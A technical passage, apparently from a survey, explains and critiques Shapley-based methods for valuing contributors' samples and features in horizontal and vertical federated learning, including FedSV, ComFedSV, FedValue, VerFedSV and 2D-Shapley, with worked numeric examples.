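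When the model stays fixed, a removed feature also has to be replaced with something, such as a grey square, an average or another person's income, and the scores depend on which replacement the analyst chooses. Retraining without the row or column avoids that choice. Comparing SAGE values for columns with Data Shapley values for rows therefore means comparing a finished model's reliance on its inputs with the data's contribution to training. A fair comparison of rows and columns requires both sets of values to come from retrained models.

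## One dataset split by samples and then by features: a cervical cancer experiment

Wang, Dang and Zhou (2019), in *Measure Contribution of Participants in Federated Learning*, valued holders of samples and holders of features on the same medical dataset, but retrained the model only when valuing the holders of samples. They had insurance companies in mind, and knew of no earlier attempt to measure contributions in federated learning.

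The dataset records risk factors for cervical cancer in 855 patients. It has 15 features, such as age, number of pregnancies and years of smoking, and the label is the result of a biopsy. The model is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, set to output a probability of cancer. Wang and colleagues simulated the contributors by splitting the table first by patient, into five groups of about 171, and then by feature, into five groups of three.

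### Deleting a contributor's samples

For the horizontal partition, they deleted one contributor's samples, retrained the SVM and measured how far its predictions moved. With D_k for the samples of contributor k, the score is

$$I_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\hat y_j-\hat y_j^{-D_k}\right|,$$

where ŷ_j is the original prediction for patient j and the second term is the prediction after retraining without D_k.

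Suppose that deleting one contributor's samples changes the predicted risks of three patients from 20%, 50% and 90% to 30%, 40% and 90%. The score is (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7 percentage points. If the first two patients are healthy, the deletion makes the first prediction worse and the second better, but both changes raise the score. A contributor with many wrong labels could therefore get a high score by distorting the model.

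The score also averages over the patients the model was trained on, including those just deleted. It may partly reflect how closely the original model fitted the contributor's own patients, which is a poor guide to how useful their data are for predicting other people's risk.

Wang and colleagues originally define a contributor's influence as the sum of the scores from deleting its samples one at a time, and propose deleting them all together as a faster approximation. The two results can differ widely. If one sample raises every prediction by 5 points and another lowers every prediction by 5, the separate scores sum to 10, but deleting both changes nothing. For two identical samples, the sum can be far below the effect of deleting both. Joint deletion is the better measure for payment, since a contributor who leaves takes all its data. But it is still a form of leave-one-out, so two hospitals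 with identical records would both score close to zero.

### Merging a contributor's features

For the vertical partition, Wang and colleagues trained one SVM on all 15 features, using 70% of the patients, and it classified 95.42% of the others correctly. They then treated one contributor's three features as a single merged feature G, which is either entirely present or entirely absent. Let Δ_Q(x) be how far the prediction for patient x moves when the features in Q take their true values and the rest stay at reference values. The contributor's score for that patient is the Shapley value

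$$\phi_G(x)=\frac1m\sum_{Q\subseteq M\setminus\{G\}}\binom{m-1}{|Q|}^{-1}\left[\Delta_{Q\cup\{G\}}(x)-\Delta_Q(x)\right].$$

M contains the merged feature and the other contributors' 12 separate features, so m is 13. Repeating the calculation with each contributor's features merged in turn gives five scores.

The formal definition uses conditional averaging, but the algorithm marks an absent feature as missing or, if the model cannot handle missing entries, sets it to the median of its column. The median is an awkward choice for yes-or-no features. If most patients do not smoke, the median is "non-smoker", so hiding a non-smoker's answer leaves the model's input unchanged.

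Merging keeps the scores of individual features private and prevents some impossible inputs. For example, a contributor that holds both whether a patient smokes and for how many years hides the two together, so the model never scores a non-smoker with ten years of smoking.

Wang and colleagues wanted the merged score to equal the sum of the scores that the contributor's features would get separately. They state that either of two assumptions is enough:

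- **No net interaction.** For a contributor's set of features P, compare the effect of adding all of P to Q with the sum of the effects of adding each feature alone: $\delta_P(Q)=\Delta_{Q\cup P}-\Delta_Q-\sum_{i\in P}(\Delta_{Q\cup\{i\}}-\Delta_Q)$. A weighted sum of these differences, over all sets Q of other contributors' features, is zero.
- **Purely additive features.** Each feature j has the same effect whatever else is known, so that $\Delta_{Q\cup\{j\}}=\Delta_Q+\Delta_{\{j\}}$.

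The second assumption is sufficient, but it is so strong that no averaging would be needed. The first is too weak, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose one contributor holds features a and b, another holds c, and the prediction is 6 points above its baseline when exactly two of the three are known and at its baseline otherwise. The joint effect of a and b is then 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects when c is unknown, and 12 points less when c is known. These differences cancel under the paper's weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the assumption holds. The three features have identical roles and no effect in total, so each scores 0. But if a and b are merged into one feature, it adds 6 points when it comes before c and 0 when it comes after, so it scores the average, 3. The equality holds if the effect of each of the contributor's features never depends on which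 of its others are known, but there is no reason to expect that of an SVM of the kind used here, because it is nonlinear.

Another difficulty is that the five scores come from five different games. Suppose any one of the 15 features is enough to raise a prediction by 10 points, and adding more has no further effect. Scored separately, each feature gets 0.67, so each contributor's three features total 2. A merged feature is credited with the 10 points only if it comes before all 12 others, which happens in one order in 13, so each contributor scores 0.77 and the five scores total 3.8 instead of 10. Wang and colleagues considered merging each contributor's features in a single game with five merged features, but expected less accurate results. That version gives each contributor exactly 2 in this example, and its scores always add up to the full effect.

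### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

The scores in this experiment cannot be used to compare a hospital that supplies 171 patients with one that supplies three features. The first hospital's score is the average size of a change after retraining, while the second's is a share of a patient's prediction from a fixed model. Neither score measures accuracy. The second can be positive or negative, but its sign does not indicate quality, because a positive score means that the features raised the predicted risk, whether or not the patient had cancer.

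Wang and colleagues conclude that their measurements are fair and reliable, but they chart the scores without a reference value to check them against, and do not quantify how far the merged scores are from the sums they are meant to approximate. Five contributors form only 31 non-empty subsets, so retraining a small SVM on each would have given exact Shapley values for test accuracy as a reference, once for the groups of patients and once for the groups of features. Both sets of values would have been in the same units and used the same counterfactual. This calculation would be less practical in a real federation, where each subset would need its own joint training run.

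### Holders of samples: completing the missing rounds

Later methods reduce the cost by reusing the models that contributors produce during ordinary federated training. In each round, contributors improve the shared model on their own data, and a server averages the models from a random selection of them to save communication. The server can also average the models of any subset S of that selection and test the result. The utility of S in round t is the fall in test loss,

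$$U_t(S)=\ell(w_t)-\ell(w_{t+1}^{S}),$$

from the current shared model w_t to the average model of S. The federated Shapley value (FedSV), a method from 2020, computes Shapley values among the contributors selected in each round, gives the others zero for that round, and adds up the rounds.

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found that chance has a large effect on these values. They trained a digit classifier for ten rounds with ten contributors, two of which had identical data, and selected three contributors at random each round. Each round has a 47% chance of including exactly one of the identical pair, in which case only that one earns credit. In 65% of 50 repetitions, the pair's final values differed by more than half of the larger one. The two values are equal on average over many runs, but a federation normally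 trains its model once.

Their remedy, the completed federated Shapley value (ComFedSV), estimates what the unselected contributors would have added. It arranges the utilities in a matrix with a row for each round and a column for each subset of contributors. With ten contributors the matrix has 1,024 columns, and a round with three selected contributors reveals only eight entries. ComFedSV fills in the rest in the way that a recommender system predicts ratings for films a user has not seen. It gives each round t a short list of numbers w_t and each subset S another list h_S, and chooses them to minimise

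$$\sum_{t}\sum_{S\subseteq I_t}\left(U_t(S)-w_t^{\top}h_S\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert W\rVert^2+\lVert H\rVert^2\right),$$

where I_t is the selection in round t, W and H collect the lists, and the last term discourages large numbers. (The w_t here is a list for the round, not the shared model.) The product of two lists estimates a missing utility. Each contributor's value is then its Shapley value among all contributors, selected or not, summed over the rounds.

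Short lists can be enough because subsets with similar data have similar columns in the matrix, and neighbouring rounds have similar rows, since the shared model changes little between them. Fan and colleagues prove that, for smooth and strongly convex losses, the length needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds and does not depend on the number of contributors. For neural networks they have only empirical evidence. The method also requires at least one round in which the server selects every contributor, because it cannot estimate the value of a contributor who was never selected.

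If the absolute errors in each column of the completed matrix sum to at most δ, two interchangeable contributors among N receive values within 4δ/N of each other. In practice the server cannot calculate δ because it does not have the missing entries, but Fan and colleagues computed those entries for their experiments. The interchangeable contributors' values were closer under ComFedSV than under FedSV on all four datasets. When ten contributors had different amounts of noise in their data, ComFedSV ranked them almost as well as the full matrix did. ComFedSV took roughly three times as long to calculate as FedSV when the server selected 30% of contributors per round.

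Even a perfectly completed matrix does not reproduce the results of retraining. Every round starts from a shared model already trained on earlier contributions, so the utility of a subset in round 50 includes the benefit of everyone's contributions in the first 49. ComFedSV treats identical contributors alike, but it does not estimate what would have happened if one of them had never joined.

### Estimating values without retraining

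Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced DIG-FL, a single framework for both partitions, in *Efficient Participant Contribution Evaluation for Horizontal and Vertical Federated Learning*. According to *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024), DIG-FL and VerFedSV, a method for holders of features, both estimate each contributor's Shapley value during training without retraining the model. *GTG-Shapley* (2021), a method for holders of samples, rebuilds models for different subsets of contributors from stored gradient updates and selectively samples the orders of contributors.

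Even with these savings, values computed one round at a time ignore how an early update affects later ones. *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian et al., 2026) therefore gives each sample an immediate score and a "ripple" score. The immediate score depends on how well the sample's gradient aligns with the gradient of the validation loss. The ripple score tracks the change the sample causes in the shared model over a set number of later rounds and adds up its effects on the validation loss. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how much of the change survives. A lasting effect therefore counts once for each round it persists, whereas MAGIC counts only the effect on the final model.

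Over 100 rounds, Ripple Shapley took about twice as long as training without valuation. FedSV took 100 times as long, and another Shapley method, AFedSV+, 128 times. Ripple Shapley is faster because it approximates the curvature in a small number of directions.

Owen sampling reduces the number of subsets to test. Imagine that each contributor arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. At time q, each of the others has arrived with probability q, so the Shapley value of contributor j can be written as

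$$\phi_j=\int_0^1 e_j(q)\,dq,$$

where e_j(q) is the expected gain from adding j to a group that includes each other contributor with probability q. For the two duplicates worth 10 points, e(q) is 10(1 − q), and the integral gives the familiar 5. KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, sample groups at several levels of q and stop adding contributors to a group once little gain remains. They prove that the estimates converge as the numbers of levels and samples grow. Their experiments used only two levels, however, 1/2 and 1. Averaging e(q) over those two would give each duplicate 2.5.

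The experiments measured the accuracy of the shared model when the server used the estimates to select contributors and weight their updates, but did not compare the estimates with exact values. With 100 contributors and the same number of utility evaluations for every method, KhademSohi and colleagues report up to 23% higher final accuracy than competing methods. The gain over ordinary sampling of random orders was much smaller, at most 4.2 percentage points. It was below one point in 23 of 30 settings, including two where ordinary sampling did better. Ordinary sampling also beat GTG-Shapley in 29 of the 30 settings.

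For holders of features, *PS-MI* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures the utility of a set of features by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, instead of by model accuracy, so no training is needed. The method estimates this reduction from nearest neighbours and evaluates only a sample of the possible subsets, taking more from groups whose utilities could vary widely. Its results had a correlation of up to 0.99 with exact values for this utility, and it was up to 592 times faster than its competitors.

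Part of the motivation was that values based on accuracy depend on the model. For four contributors to a bank dataset, values from logistic regression and from a neural network had a correlation of only 0.45, though four points are too few to estimate a correlation well. The neural network's accuracy was 78.9% with features from the contributor ranked first under logistic regression, compared with 80.7% with features from the contributor ranked first under the neural network. Training logistic regressions on all 15 subsets of contributors took about eight hours.

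### Explaining a gap between two contributors

A contributor that receives less than another may want to know why. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, answer with the smallest set of data whose transfer would reverse the ranking. If contributor A has a higher Shapley value than B, the explanation is the smallest subset T of A's data for which

$$\phi(A\setminus T)<\phi(B\cup T),$$

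with both values recalculated after the transfer. A small T means that a few pieces of data account for A's lead, and a large one that the advantage is spread widely.

Suppose A has three samples that always add 6, 3 and 1 points, and B's data always add 7. A leads by 10 to 7. Moving the 3-point sample to B reverses the order, because A falls to 7 and B rises to 10. Moving the 6-point sample instead would also reverse it, so the smallest set need not be unique. Deleting the 3-point sample rather than moving it would leave A and B tied at 7.

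Si and Pei assume that more data never lower the utility. A solution then always exists, since A can transfer everything. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to choose the fewest sets that together include every item in a list. One contributor holds all the sets, the other holds none, and a collection has positive utility only if it includes every item. Any transfer that reverses the ranking must then be a complete cover. The utility in their proof can fall when sets are added, which violates their assumption. The proof can be repaired by giving every complete cover a utility of 1 and adding one item that appears in only one set, so that no two covers can exist without a set in common.

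Their approximate algorithm, SV-Exp, estimates the gap directly instead of subtracting two noisy Shapley values. For n contributors, their formula simplifies to

$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S}\binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1}\left[U(S\cup\{A\})-U(S\cup\{B\})\right],$$

where S runs over the subsets of the other contributors. The algorithm then works greedily:

1. For each piece of data in A, estimate how the gap would change if it moved to B. Spend most of the computation on the pieces that look most promising.
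2. Move the piece that narrows the gap most.
3. Estimate the gap again, and repeat until B is ahead.

Si and Pei compared it with exhaustive search on 40 records from a breast cancer dataset, divided among three contributors. The Monte Carlo method in the table tries subsets in order of size, like the exhaustive search, but estimates the Shapley values by sampling. Overlap is the number of records found in both a method's answer and the exact answer, divided by the number found in at least one of them.

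| Task | Exact size | Monte Carlo size | SV-Exp size | Monte Carlo overlap | SV-Exp overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation | 2.50 | 2.14 | 4.20 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 2.83 | 2.60 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The sets Monte Carlo finds are smaller on average than the smallest sets that work, so some of them must fail to reverse the ranking. SV-Exp usually selects more records than necessary, and most of them differ from those in the smallest working set. It does better than Monte Carlo on larger problems. With 15 contributors and logistic regression on the full dataset, its transfers reversed the estimated ranking in 92% of completed trials, compared with 67% for Monte Carlo, which often ran out of time. But SV-Exp has to train new models at every step, and Si and Pei expect it to be inefficient for large datasets and complex networks.

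The same definition works for features and for samples. Using a dataset of Boston house prices, Si and Pei gave seven social features to one contributor and two property features to another. The social features had the higher Shapley value, but moving two of them, the share of lower-status residents and the pupil–teacher ratio, to the other contributor reversed the order. The crime rate had a larger regression coefficient than the pupil–teacher ratio, but it overlapped more with the share of lower-status residents, so moving it along with that share would have had less effect.

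For samples, Si and Pei divided 800 hotel bookings among 12 contributors, one for each month, and predicted cancellations. March and April had similar Shapley values, 1.67 and 1.78, both well above January's 0.71. Reversing March's lead over January took 19% of March's bookings on average, while reversing April's lead took 54% of April's. Si and Pei attribute this to April's bookings being less like January's, and a measure of the distance between the months' data supports this. However, the explanation for April against January contained anywhere from 13 to 40 of April's 45 bookings, depending on the run of the algorithm, whereas the one for May against January contained the same 18 bookings every time. A contributor who wants to contest a payment using such a list should first run the algorithm several times.

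## Valuing a feature supplier before training: FedValue

A bank that wants outside data for its loan-default model may have to choose suppliers and agree on payment before any model exists. Suppliers may refuse even a trial training run until they know what they will earn. Han, Wang and Wu designed FedValue for this situation (*Data Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning*, 2021). It scores each supplier by how much its features reveal about the label beyond what the bank's own features reveal. The bank is the task party, which holds the labels and some features, and the suppliers are data parties, which hold only other features of the same customers.

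### Conditional mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no outcome has one bit of uncertainty if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely. Conditional mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty about the label when someone who already knows the bank's features also learns the supplier's:

$$I(X_d;Y\mid X_t)=H(Y\mid X_t)-H(Y\mid X_t,X_d).$$

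Here Y is the label, X_t the bank's features, X_d the supplier's features, and H the average remaining uncertainty. Suppose the bank knows whether each of its eight customers has a job, and a phone company knows whether each has missed any bills.

| Number of customers | Employed (bank) | Missed bills (phone company) | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

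All the employed customers repaid, so the bank has no uncertainty about them. It has one bit of uncertainty about each of the others, an average of 0.5 bits over all eight. The phone company's feature removes this uncertainty, so its conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits. On its own, the feature would provide 0.81 bits, but the bank can already learn 0.31 of those from employment.

This score does not depend on any particular model but corresponds to an ideal one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the mutual information between features and a label equals how much those features reduce the lowest cross-entropy loss any classifier could achieve. (Cross-entropy penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability.) FedValue therefore compares the best possible models with and without a supplier's features. This is the retraining counterfactual, whereas SAGE hides features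 from a fixed model. An ideal model can ignore useless features, so the score is never negative, although noisy features can make a real model worse.

### Sharing the information among suppliers

With several suppliers, FedValue takes the Shapley value of the information they add. If M is the set of m suppliers, supplier d receives

$$\phi_d=\frac1m\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{d\}}\binom{m-1}{|S|}^{-1} I(X_d;Y\mid X_S,X_t).$$

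Han and colleagues call this Shapley-CMI. The values sum to the information that all the suppliers together add to the bank's features.

Suppliers A and B each hold one yes-or-no feature, and a bank has no useful features of its own. The label, whether a customer defaults, has one bit of uncertainty. In the first case, the two features are identical and determine the label. In the second, they are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and the label is their exclusive or, so a customer defaults if exactly one feature is "yes". Knowing just one feature then leaves the chance of default at 50%.

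| | Information from A alone | From B alone | From both | Credit if A comes first | Shapley-CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical features | 1 | 1 | 1 | A 1, B 0 | 0.5 each |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 0 | 1 | A 0, B 1 | 0.5 each |

Valuing the suppliers in a fixed order would give all the credit to the first supplier when their features are identical, and to the second in the exclusive-or case. Valuing each supplier alone would count the identical features twice and give neither supplier credit in the exclusive-or case. The Shapley rule avoids both problems by averaging each supplier's added value over the two orders.

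As with samples, however, the bank cannot tell from the values alone which combination to buy. If two suppliers have identical features, it needs only one of them, but if the label is the exclusive or of their features, it needs both or neither. It should therefore also look at how much information each group of suppliers provides, which is already computed when the Shapley values are calculated exactly.

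### Why the bank's features come first

A longer version of the paper appeared in *MIS Quarterly* in March 2026 (Han, Wang and colleagues, *Data Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning*) and renames the score MShapley-CMI. *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* describes the rule as a "master-conditioned" Shapley value. Zheng, Huang and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) that the rule puts the task party first in every order, so it measures each supplier's contribution against a table that already includes the bank's features.

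This can lower or raise a supplier's value. Suppose the bank itself holds A's feature and B is the only supplier.

| Value of supplier B | Identical features | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|
| Bank always first | 0 | 1 |
| Bank treated as another player | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If B's feature repeats the bank's, B adds nothing. If the label is the exclusive or of the two features, the bank's feature is useless alone, but adding B's makes the prediction perfect, so B receives all the credit. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that reversing the order of two neighbouring groups transfers a fixed amount of credit between them. Going first gives a group more credit when the two overlap and less when they complement each other.

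Putting the bank first suits a purchasing decision because the bank has its own data whether or not it buys more. Zheng and colleagues tested the same principle on samples, in a setting where an organisation with some original data had to choose extra training examples derived from it. On three datasets, valuing the extra examples with the original data always present generally led to more accurate models than ordinary Data Shapley, which also credits examples for information the organisation already has.

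The rule does not determine how the bank and the suppliers should share the profit. It credits the suppliers with all the added information, including information that is useful only when combined with the bank's features. If the bank paid the suppliers all the resulting profit in proportion to these values, it would gain nothing from the deal.

### Counting customers without pooling the records

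To calculate Shapley-CMI, the parties only need to count customers with particular combinations of values. For a single supplier and n customers, the estimate is

$$\hat I=\frac1n\sum_{x_d,x_t,y}N(x_d,x_t,y)\,\log_2\frac{N(x_t)\,N(x_d,x_t,y)}{N(x_d,x_t)\,N(x_t,y)},$$

where N counts the customers with the values in brackets. In the earlier example, one of these counts is the number of unemployed customers who missed bills and defaulted. The bank can list its unemployed defaulters and the phone company can list everyone who missed bills, so they need only the number of names on both lists.

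FedValue obtains this number using two outside servers:

1. The parties agree on a way to encrypt customer IDs and create several encrypted versions of each one. They tell a validation server which versions belong together.
2. Each party lists the customers with the relevant values and adds an agreed number of decoy customers.
3. The parties send the encrypted lists to a computation server. It finds the IDs that appear on every list, tells the parties how many there are, and sends the IDs themselves to the validation server.
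4. The validation server checks that every customer appears the right number of times and reports its own count.
5. If the counts agree, the parties divide by the number of versions per customer and subtract the decoys.

With three versions of each ID, 450 decoys and 50 real matches, both servers should report 1,500. The parties then calculate 1,500/3 − 450 = 50. To report a false count, a computation server would have to guess which encrypted IDs belong together. The decoys expose a false report of zero and make it harder for the servers to learn how common each value is. The scheme depends on the two servers not colluding.

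Laskurain, Aguirre-Ortuzar and Zurutuza (2025) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Feature Valuation in Vertical Federated Learning Using Shapley-CMI and PSI Permutation* that nobody can work out which lists the parties should send next. The parties have to go through many combinations of values, but none of them knows what values the others hold, and the server only compares the lists it receives. In their version, each party sorts its customers into groups for every feature and sends all the groups, with disguised IDs, to a single server. The server then tries the features in different orders and counts only the combinations that occur.

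This version matched the values computed on unencrypted data to four decimal places on a dataset of 178 wines. But it lacks FedValue's second server and decoys, so the parties must trust its single server to follow the procedure. It also starts each order with no features and scores all 13 features, including the task party's own. Its scores therefore do not measure what suppliers add to the task party's data, although the paper's formula does.

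### Tests on six datasets

Han and colleagues tested FedValue on six public datasets with 178 to 30,000 samples and 13 to 57 features. They divided the features at random among a task party and several data parties, giving each party one, two or three features. They repeated each experiment 50 times, each time on a random 80% of the samples.

No dataset comes with true supplier values, so the FedValue experiments compared Shapley-CMI with SHAP scores from trained models. Of the five kinds of model trained, only those with accuracy close to the best were used, and each party's features were merged into one for scoring, as in the cervical cancer experiment. The correlation between Shapley-CMI and the average SHAP scores was above 0.8 in nearly all settings.

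The agreement was weaker for some individual models. On a dataset for detecting Parkinson's disease, the correlation was above 0.8 with the SHAP scores of boosted decision trees but below 0.6 with those of a neural network. The trees were more accurate (90.8% against 85.6%), and Han and colleagues take this as evidence that their score reflects the data's real value. This is plausible, but the score would still mislead a bank that intends to use the neural network about which suppliers its model depends on. SHAP is also an indirect check on the score, since it does not measure accuracy.

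Laskurain and colleagues found a similar pattern in the wine data. Their Shapley-CMI scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with the SHAP scores of a random forest, and the same three features rank highest under both methods. But Shapley-CMI spreads the credit much more evenly. The strongest feature receives 12% of the total, compared with 29% under SHAP, and one of the weakest receives 5% instead of 0.5%.

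In a separate speed test, FedValue took ten minutes on an ordinary laptop for five data parties and 100,000 samples, of which only 10,000 were real and the rest were decoys. Each party had a single yes-or-no feature. With ten times as many samples, the calculation took less than two hours. The time rose almost exponentially with the number of parties and with the number of features per party, so Han and colleagues recommend sampling random orders when there are many parties. On the two datasets with the most features, the error fell steeply as the number of orders rose from 100 to 1,200, and they chose 5,000.

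### Binning and sparse counts

Counting works only for features with a limited number of values, so Han and colleagues sorted continuous features into five bins of equal width. This can destroy information. If one customer earns €1 million and the rest earn between €20,000 and €100,000, each bin is €196,000 wide and all the others fall into the lowest one. Income then appears almost worthless, however useful it would be to a real model.

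Having many features causes the opposite error. Ten random coin flips per customer are unrelated to who will default, but they have 1,024 possible combinations, so about 91 of 100 customers would have a combination that nobody else shares. The combination would then appear to determine each of those customers' outcomes. If half the customers default, the estimated information would be about 0.95 bits instead of zero. A supplier could therefore earn money by adding meaningless columns.

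The wine dataset has 178 samples and 13 features, and splitting each feature into five bins gives 1.2 billion possible combinations. Once every wine has its own combination, further features seem to add nothing, so the Shapley values depend mostly on what each feature adds to small groups of others. This may be why the ranking still agrees fairly well with SHAP, and why weak features receive so much credit in Laskurain and colleagues' results.

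Han and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be unreliable for data with many features. They suggest that each party first compress its features using principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a few combinations that capture most of their variation. Each party can do this privately, but the compression does not use the label, so it may discard a feature that varies little but predicts default well.

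PS-MI, Zhou and colleagues' method, avoids binning. For each customer, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar customer with the same label, then counts how many customers with any label are within that distance. A low count means the features separate the labels well, so the estimated information is high. Each supplier scrambles its own features with a random projection and adds noise before calculating distances. Squared distances add up across suppliers, so the same calculations can be reused for different groups of suppliers. Unlike FedValue, PS-MI does not condition on the task party's features, so a supplier can receive credit for information the bank already has.

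### VerFedSV: valuing suppliers during training

Even a perfect estimate of the information in a supplier's features would not show whether a particular model can use that information. In *Fair and Efficient Contribution Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead use the vertical federated Shapley value (VerFedSV), which measures how much each supplier improves the model during training.

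In vertical training, each supplier uses its own part of the model to convert a customer's features into one or more numbers, called an embedding. It sends the embedding to the task party, which combines the suppliers' embeddings into a prediction and returns the gradients that each supplier needs to improve its part. In Fan and colleagues' basic setting, the task party adds the embeddings together. The utility of a set S of suppliers at time t is

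$$U_t(S)=\ell\Big(\sum_{m}h_m^{t-1}\Big)-\ell\Big(\sum_{m\in S}h_m^{t}+\sum_{m\notin S}h_m^{t-1}\Big),$$

where h_m^t is supplier m's embedding at time t and ℓ is the average loss over the customers. It is the fall in loss when the suppliers in S use their new embeddings and the others keep their old ones. VerFedSV calculates each supplier's Shapley value at every time step and averages the results.

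Suppose the correct output for one customer is 6. Supplier A's embedding changes from 1 to 3 and supplier B's from 1 to 2. The squared error starts at (6 − 2)² = 16. It falls to 4 if only A updates, to 9 if only B does, and to 1 if both do. A reduces the error by 12 if it updates first and by 8 if it updates second, so its value is the average, 10. B reduces it by 7 or 3, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the total reduction of 15.

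None of this requires retraining, but some embeddings may be missing, because suppliers that train synchronously send them only for the current batch of customers. Fan and colleagues estimate the missing embeddings by matrix completion, as in ComFedSV.

When suppliers train at their own pace, VerFedSV also gives a higher value to those with more computing power, since they can update more embeddings. Fan and colleagues consider this fair and criticise scores like FedValue's for leaving computing power out. Computing power does contribute to training, but including it means that two suppliers with identical features can receive different values. A bank that wants to pay only for data would need to separate the value of the data from that of the computing power.

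Fan and colleagues also object that every supplier needs access to the labels to calculate conditional mutual information, and Zhou and colleagues repeat the objection. FedValue's protocol does not require this. The bank sends encrypted lists and the suppliers receive only counts, though counts can leak information.

The exclusive-or example shows how far the two methods can differ. FedValue gives each supplier 0.5 bits. Suppose the model adds one number from each supplier and predicts default when the total is high enough. The totals for the two kinds of customer who default, yes–no and no–yes, add up to the same amount as the totals for the two kinds who repay, yes–yes and no–no. The defaulting totals therefore cannot both be higher than both repaying totals, so the model can never learn the rule. Under FedValue, the bank would be paying for information that its model cannot use, whereas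 VerFedSV would find no lasting improvement to attribute to the suppliers. *Vertical Federated Learning* distinguishes systems that combine embeddings with a fixed rule from those in which the task party trains a further model on them, and such a model could learn exclusive or.

VerFedSV measures only how much a supplier's updates improved the model, because a supplier outside S still has its previous embedding in the prediction. Like ComFedSV, it does not show how well the model would have done if the supplier had never joined.

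### Methods for each stage

*A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) sorts 22 works by the stage at which they score suppliers or features.

| Stage | Number of works | Examples | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | FedValue, VF-PS | Choosing suppliers |
| Before and during training | 2 | FedSDG-FS, HI-GAS | Selecting features, rewarding suppliers |
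| During training | 12 | VerFedSV, DIG-FL | Improving the model, rewarding participation |
| When the model makes predictions | 6 | Merged party features, EVFL, Falcon | Explaining predictions, sharing income |

VF-PS, like FedValue, uses mutual information, but it looks for the most informative group of suppliers instead of dividing credit among them, so it is better suited to a bank that can afford only a few. FedSDG-FS estimates each feature's importance before training, then removes weak features during training. HI-GAS scores the quality and quantity of the data beforehand and the accuracy of local models later. EVFL and Falcon explain the predictions of a finished model, EVFL with counterfactual examples and Falcon with techniques such as LIME.

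Newer work has added to the small first group. PS-MI and Laskurain and colleagues' protocol, both from 2025, need no trained model. Neither does the 2026 version of FedValue, which Han and colleagues illustrate with case studies on recommendations and loan defaults. A bank could use such a method to choose its suppliers and base part of their payment on a later score, since informative features may still be of little use to the model it eventually trains.

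## Valuing a block of samples and features: 2D-Shapley

FedValue is for suppliers that describe the same customers, and Data Shapley is for contributors that record the same features. The four institutions in the credit-score example fit neither case. Bank 1's block of data, for example, contains only bank features, and only for the customers of region 1. Liu and colleagues designed 2D-Shapley to value such blocks, and present their work as the first focused study of data valuation without shared samples or features.

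### The hole left by a missing block

To value bank 1's block by retraining, an analyst would train a model on the other three blocks and compare it with a model trained on all four. But the three remaining blocks do not form a complete table:

| | Bank features | Shop features |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in region 1 | *missing* | Shop 1 |
| Customers in region 2 | Bank 2 | Shop 2 |

Most models need the same features for every sample. If bank 1's block is missing, the analyst could discard the customers of region 1. The remaining complete table is worth 14 points in the earlier example, so losing bank 1 would appear to reduce the value by 24 − 14 = 10 points. If the analyst discards the bank features instead, the remaining table is worth 10 points and the apparent loss is 14. Either way, the analyst also discards someone else's block, shop 1's in the first case and bank 2's in the second.

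Imputation keeps all three blocks. The analyst might give every customer in region 1 the average income of customers in region 2. If a model trained on the completed table gained 20 points, losing bank 1 would reduce the gain by only 4 points.

Liu and colleagues also object to the ordinary symmetry axiom, under which renumbering the pieces does not change their values. Suppose the left-hand blocks contain temperatures and the right-hand blocks humidity readings. Swapping two rows or two columns of the table does not affect a model, but moving humidity readings into the temperature column could ruin it. They conclude that the values a fair rule assigns should stay the same when whole rows or columns are reordered, but not when blocks are shuffled arbitrarily.

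### Flattening the blocks into a list

The simplest approach ignores the rows and columns, treats the four blocks as four players and computes their ordinary Shapley values. Four players can form 15 non-empty groups. Nine of these are complete tables, whose utilities are the entries of the table h. The other six have gaps. They are the two diagonal pairs (bank 1 with shop 2, and shop 1 with bank 2) and the four groups of three blocks.

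The results depend on how the analyst handles those six groups. In the table below, "discarding" means training on whichever complete part of the group gives the best model. "Imputation" means filling the gaps, with an assumed gain of 12 points for either diagonal pair and 20 for any three blocks.

| Block | Standalone gain | Flattened, discarding | Flattened, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
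| Shop 1 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Bank 2 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Shop 2 | 8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Shop 2 has a higher value than bank 2 if the analyst discards data, but the two values are equal under imputation. Neither version matches the values for whole columns. The two banks total 13.3 points in both versions, while the Shapley value of the bank features is 14.

Liu and colleagues use flattening with column averages as their baseline and call it 1D-Shapley.

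### A difference between four complete tables

2D-Shapley avoids incomplete tables altogether. Let i be a sample group and j a feature group, and let S and F be sets of other sample groups and feature groups. Write S⁺ for S with i added, and F⁺ for F with j added. The marginal contribution of block (i, j) is

$$M^{ij}(S,F)=h(S^{+},F^{+})+h(S,F)-h(S^{+},F)-h(S,F^{+}).$$

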